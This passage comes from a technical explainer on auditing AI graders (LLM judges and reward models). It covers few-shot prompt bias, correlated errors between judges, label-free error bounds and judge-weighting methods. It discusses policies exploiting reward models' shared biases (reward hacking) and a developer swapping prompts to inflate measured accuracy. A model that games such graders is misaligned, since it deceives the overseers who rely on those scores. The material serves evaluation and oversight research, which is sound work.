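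With three "yes" examples out of four, measured accuracy on the NExT-QA benchmark was 82.2%, 26.8 points higher than the average with the other sets of examples. On a second benchmark, MSVD-QA, it was 15.6 points higher. The model that wrote the answers also saw the examples, so the examples might have changed its answers. To rule this out, Ahmad and colleagues used 200 answers from each benchmark that were identical under every prompt. Two people judged each answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. The NExT-QA results were as follows.

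| "Yes" examples | Judge accepts | People accept | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |

Mostly negative examples did not lower the acceptance rate as much as mostly positive ones raised it. The researchers suggest that the judge is already biased towards "yes", so positive examples add to that bias while negative ones must first overcome it. Measuring the judge's internal probabilities would have tested this explanation, but they did not do so.

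The evidence comes from one set of mostly positive examples, which also had a different mix of question types from the other sets. The researchers argue that this mix could not explain such a large jump, because accuracy varied by only about 9 points between question types. When the prompt had a single example, "yes" examples again led to higher scores than "no" examples, by 5 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other. The experiment also used only one small judge, and the examples might affect a stronger one less.

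The risk for an auditor is that someone edits the prompt after the labels come in. With the first balanced set, the judge's average error was −1 point, so the PPI correction would add 1. If the developer then switched to the mostly positive examples, the old correction would turn the new 86% into 87%, although people accept 56.5%. Checking J would not have revealed the problem, because sensitivity rose about as much as specificity fell. Calculated from the counts in the table, J was 0.17 with the first balanced set and 0.18 with the skewed one. Auditors therefore need to see the two error rates separately and confirm that the prompt they tested is still in use.

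Balancing the examples is an easy precaution that removed most of the overstatement here, but the judge was still unreliable. With the first balanced set, 82 of its 200 verdicts were wrong, and the average looked right only because the false passes and false fails nearly cancelled out.

### Why comparisons alone cannot reveal a bias

Labels are expensive, so some developers try to estimate a judge's bias from its own verdicts. They add a term for a feature such as length to the Bradley–Terry model, fit the model to the judge's comparisons, and treat what remains as quality. The log-odds that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ are then

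$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)$$

where $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and $c$ is the bonus that the judge gives for elaboration. The full model has another term for the order of the answers, which a developer can estimate by swapping them.

Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons can determine $c$, because raising the quality of every elaborate answer by $\delta$ and lowering the bonus by $\delta$ leaves every predicted vote the same. For example, if the judge prefers an elaborate answer by 2 points, that answer might be 2 points better with no bonus, equally good with a bonus of 2, or 1 point worse with a bonus of 3. They confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Changing $c$ and refitting the qualities made no difference to how well the model fitted, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

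Statistical software still produces a single value, because it assumes that quality and the feature are unrelated. Whether the correction helps depends on whether that assumption is true. In tests where Xu and colleagues made elaboration independent of quality, five cheap judges found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the five best answers after the correction. On two public datasets, where longer answers tended to be better, the correction made the results worse.

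| Dataset | Source of the true ranking | Share of the best answers found, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | Human quality ratings | 52% → 43% |
| Nectar (chatbot answers) | GPT-4's rankings | 58% → 52% |

The Nectar result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 itself ranks detailed answers higher. SummEval is the clearer case because it uses human ratings. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the feature passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Confidence also correlates with quality, since language models are wrong more often when they hedge, so removing a grader's whole preference for confident answers could make it less accurate.

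A few true labels can show whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues propose applying it only if the corrected ranking agrees with some trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With 10 or more trusted comparisons, this test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials for each sample size. Those trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The test was also too cautious, since with 40 trusted comparisons it approved only 59% of the corrections where length was misleading the judge.

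An auditor can also measure the bonus directly by showing the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Quality cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the bonus. With this design, the verdicts determined $c$ in all 24 sets the researchers first tested, and more comparisons made the estimate more precise. The method needs no expert labels, but it covers only the features the auditor thinks to vary, and it doesn't show how many of the policy's answers are wrong.

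## Estimating the gap without any true labels

An auditor who has no true labels can compare graders with one another. If two graders give pass/fail verdicts on the same answers and disagree on 30% of them, exactly one of the two is wrong each time they disagree. Their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one grader is wrong on 15% of answers or more. This is true no matter how the graders work. But if they agree on every answer, their shared error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

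Comparing two graders' pass rates on the same answers gives a minimum for the larger of their gaps. If one grader passes 80% of the answers and the other passes 70%, their gaps differ by exactly 10 points, so at least one of them must overstate or understate accuracy by 5 points or more. Disagreement on individual answers doesn't show how large the gap is, because a grader's false passes and false fails cancel out in its pass rate.

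### Alarms that need no answer key

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this logic to graders with more than two possible verdicts. The auditor sets a standard, such as being right more than half the time on every type of verdict, and a program checks whether any possible answer key would let all the graders meet it. If none would, at least one grader falls short, and the program raises an alarm. As long as the questions have right answers, there are no false alarms.

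The paper's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which a grader can prefer answer A, prefer answer B or call a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and the researchers who built the benchmark.

| | Grader 2: A | Grader 2: B | Grader 2: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grader 1: B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Grader 1: tie | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Corrada-Emmanuel says that no answer key would let both graders be right more than half the time on all three verdicts, but the published counts allow one. If Grader 2 was right every time, Grader 1 was right on 3 of the 4 comparisons where A was better, 10 of the 18 where B was better and all 3 ties. On these counts, the alarm would go off only if the auditor required both graders to be right more than two-thirds of the time on every verdict.

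Both graders fell short of the 50% standard. Judged by the majority of human experts, Grader 1 was right on only 1 of the 4 comparisons where A was better, and Grader 2 on only 1 of the 7 ties. An auditor with labels could see this failure, but the logic alone didn't detect it here. Even when the alarm goes off, the auditor can't tell from it which grader is at fault.

### Graders that contradict themselves

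When graders agree, an auditor can learn more by asking them about opposite claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", of which exactly one is true. A grader that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them. If two graders each accept both, they share that error, and the auditor can prove this without knowing which claim is false.

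Suppose two graders judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, they also both accept the true claim, so the auditor can prove 6 shared errors. In the other 4, they reject the true claim, so the auditor can't distinguish these errors from correct verdicts.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models this way. On three datasets, covering inferences from short texts, questions about passages and the sentiment of film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, after adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes. The contradictions proved only that at least 2% to 11% were false. The researchers also prove that no other statistic computed from the same verdicts can raise this minimum without an assumption about which claims are true. Training a grader to be consistent weakens the check, because the grader then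 contradicts itself less often even if it is wrong just as often.

### Assuming that mistakes are independent

Statisticians can get an actual estimate of the error rate if they assume that graders make mistakes independently. Dawid and Skene published a method of this kind in 1979, and in 2014 Platanios and colleagues derived equations that link agreement rates to error rates. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are $e_i$ and $e_j$ and their mistakes are independent, their agreement rate is

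$$a_{ij} = (1-e_i)(1-e_j) + e_i e_j$$

which rearranges to

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$$

With three graders, there are three such equations and three unknown error rates. If every pair agrees on 82% of answers, the left side of each equation is 0.64, so $1-2e$ is 0.8 and each grader is wrong 10% of the time. An error rate of 90% for each grader would fit equally well, so the auditor must also assume that the graders do better than chance.

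Now suppose that all three graders fail together on a fifth of the answers, for example by passing confident falsehoods, and behave as before on the rest. Their real error rate rises to 28%. But because they always agree on that fifth, their agreement rate rises too, and the formula gives a lower error rate than before.

| What the graders do on a fifth of the answers | Agreement of each pair | Estimated error rate | Real error rate |
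|---|---|---|---|
| Make independent mistakes, as on the rest | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| All judge correctly | 85.6% | 7.8% | 8% |
| All judge wrongly | 85.6% | 7.8% | 28% |

The graders agree and disagree in the same pattern in the last two rows, so an auditor who sees only their verdicts cannot tell a set of easy answers from a set of falsehoods that fool every grader. Adding graders does not help if the falsehoods fool them too.

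Gorbett and colleagues checked the Dawid–Skene method against known labels. The share of false claims that two models both accept cannot exceed the share that the more accurate model accepts. If the method's estimate of that model's error rate is below the measured rate of shared errors, the estimate must be too low. This was the case in 132 of 379 comparisons between two models' written verdicts, and in 51 of 78 on the film reviews.

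### How often graders share mistakes

The formula is less useful in practice because real graders often fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on public benchmarks and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. The overlap was larger between accurate models, so better graders may not be more independent. Choosing graders from different companies does not ensure independence either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

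*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures what such overlap does to a panel. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The nine judges in the study had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

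Judges with quite different designs can also make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, with three cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that reason before they answer. All four judged the same essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against the same criteria, and human ratings were the labels.

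The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes on each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all. The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. Independent mistakes would have matched an estimated 50.3% of the time, after allowing for each judge's general tendency to rate too low or too high. More expensive models from the same three companies did hardly any better, repeating 94.8%. Combining the judges' verdicts never significantly beat the most accurate single judge.

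Some of these mistakes may be differences of opinion. Where an item had several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes were on items the raters disagreed about. The researchers report the same pattern for Jev on the medical replies in HealthBench. They also tested a second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider. The language models repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident mistakes on the graded ratings, against 47.9% expected, but only 44.4% on HealthBench, against 24.8% expected. The overlap therefore varies with the judge and the task, and the 96% figure should not be applied to factual errors in general.

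Language models acting as judges may also favour text they wrote. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found this preference. If the policy and all of its graders come from the same model, their agreement could partly reflect this preference, and an auditor with no human verdicts could not detect it.

### Checkers from another model family

The obvious remedy is to use graders from different model families, but the benefit depends on how accurate they are as well as on how much their mistakes overlap. If two graders accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

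$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two reward models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2%, and with a correlation of 0.26, both would accept 3.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues found those average correlations within and across families when they judged claims by applying probes to the models' activations. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher across families than within them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an auditor gains far more by finding a pair that shares few errors than by choosing models from two different companies. Pairs of probes shared fewer errors than pairs of written verdicts, but only because the probes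 were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent.

A second model can make the verdicts worse. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most people or leading experts favoured a certain option. An auditor model from another family then read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer. The table shows how often the auditor's answer was right.

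| Auditor | Hint: majority opinion | Hint: expert opinion | Hint: the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 69.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 71.5% |

Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of questions correctly on its own, despite the hint about majority opinion. As Qwen's auditor, it got only 40.0% right, far below either model's accuracy alone. Shared mistakes cannot explain a drop that large, because both models were usually right on their own. Either Qwen's reasoning misled Kimi, or something went wrong in how Kimi handled the task. Each figure comes from about 200 questions, so chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not this one.

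Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the auditor by a rule. When the rule considered only how different a model was from Qwen and how well it resisted the hints on its own, it picked Kimi every time. Kimi was the worst auditor, and average accuracy fell to 66.0%, compared with 80.5% for Qwen without an auditor. Someone without labels would have had no warning of this. When the rule also used labelled examples of how each auditor performed with Qwen, accuracy rose to 88.4%.

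### Averaging several reward models

Developers have also used several reward models during training, hoping that an ensemble would be harder to exploit than a single model. In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation. The same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the reward models in an ensemble made similar mistakes.

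The mathematics of averages explains both results. If each of $J$ reward models makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

Averaging nine reward models cuts the variance by 89% if their errors are independent, but by only 53% if the errors have a correlation of 0.4. At that correlation, no number of models can cut it by more than 60%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) applies similar reasoning to best-of-n, where a system picks the highest-scoring answer. It proves a limit on the harm that random errors can do in this setting, and under its assumptions the limit becomes tighter as the errors become less correlated. But it notes that this "does not address unobserved bias by itself".

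Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't reduce a bias that they all share. In the earlier example of a half-point lead for confident wrong answers, optimisation cut accuracy from 80% to 3%. If every reward model in an ensemble gives that lead, their average does too, and accuracy falls just as far. Some developers use the lowest score in the ensemble instead of the average, to discourage answers on which the reward models disagree. That doesn't help here either, because the reward models all agree.

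The same limit applies to panels of language models used for checking. A capable panel can expose a weaker judge's mistakes, as one did in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, but only those it does not also make.

### Giving more weight to reliable judges

Averaging treats every judge as equally good. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate each judge's reliability from the same comparisons they use to rank the models. They add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that judge $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ becomes

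$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

where $s$ is a model's quality and $\gamma_k$ is how sharply the judge responds to differences in quality. If one model is better by 1 point, a judge with $\gamma = 3$ prefers it 95% of the time, and a judge with $\gamma = 0.05$ prefers it 51% of the time. The method finds the qualities and sensitivities that best fit all the votes together, so a judge whose votes look random has little influence on the ranking.

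This works well when some judges are merely noisy. In one experiment, six weaker judges were mixed with two picked in advance as strong. The method gave those two the highest values of $\gamma$, 3.5 and 2.9, and gave the weakest judge 0.05. On data from Chatbot Arena, the method's ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.996 with a ranking based on human votes, up from 0.970 when all judges had equal weight. GPT-4, which most people then considered the best model, moved from third place to first. These tests measure agreement with human preferences, not correctness.

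Xu and colleagues state that $\gamma$ measures sensitivity to the ranking the method infers, "not ... objective correctness". They assume that the judges' errors are independent once the method accounts for quality and sensitivity, and they leave shared biases to future work. Reversing the ranking and the sign of every $\gamma$ would fit the votes equally well, so the method requires $\gamma$ to be positive. The same assumption rules out the 90% error rate in the example with three graders.

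Suppose five judges compare a confident policy with a more accurate one. Four like confidence and prefer the confident policy 80% of the time. The fifth checks the facts and prefers the accurate policy 80% of the time. The method ranks the confident policy first. Since it can't give the fact-checker a negative $\gamma$, it gives that judge a value close to zero and so treats the only reliable judge's choices as noise. Collecting more comparisons from the same five judges would make the auditor more certain of the wrong ranking.
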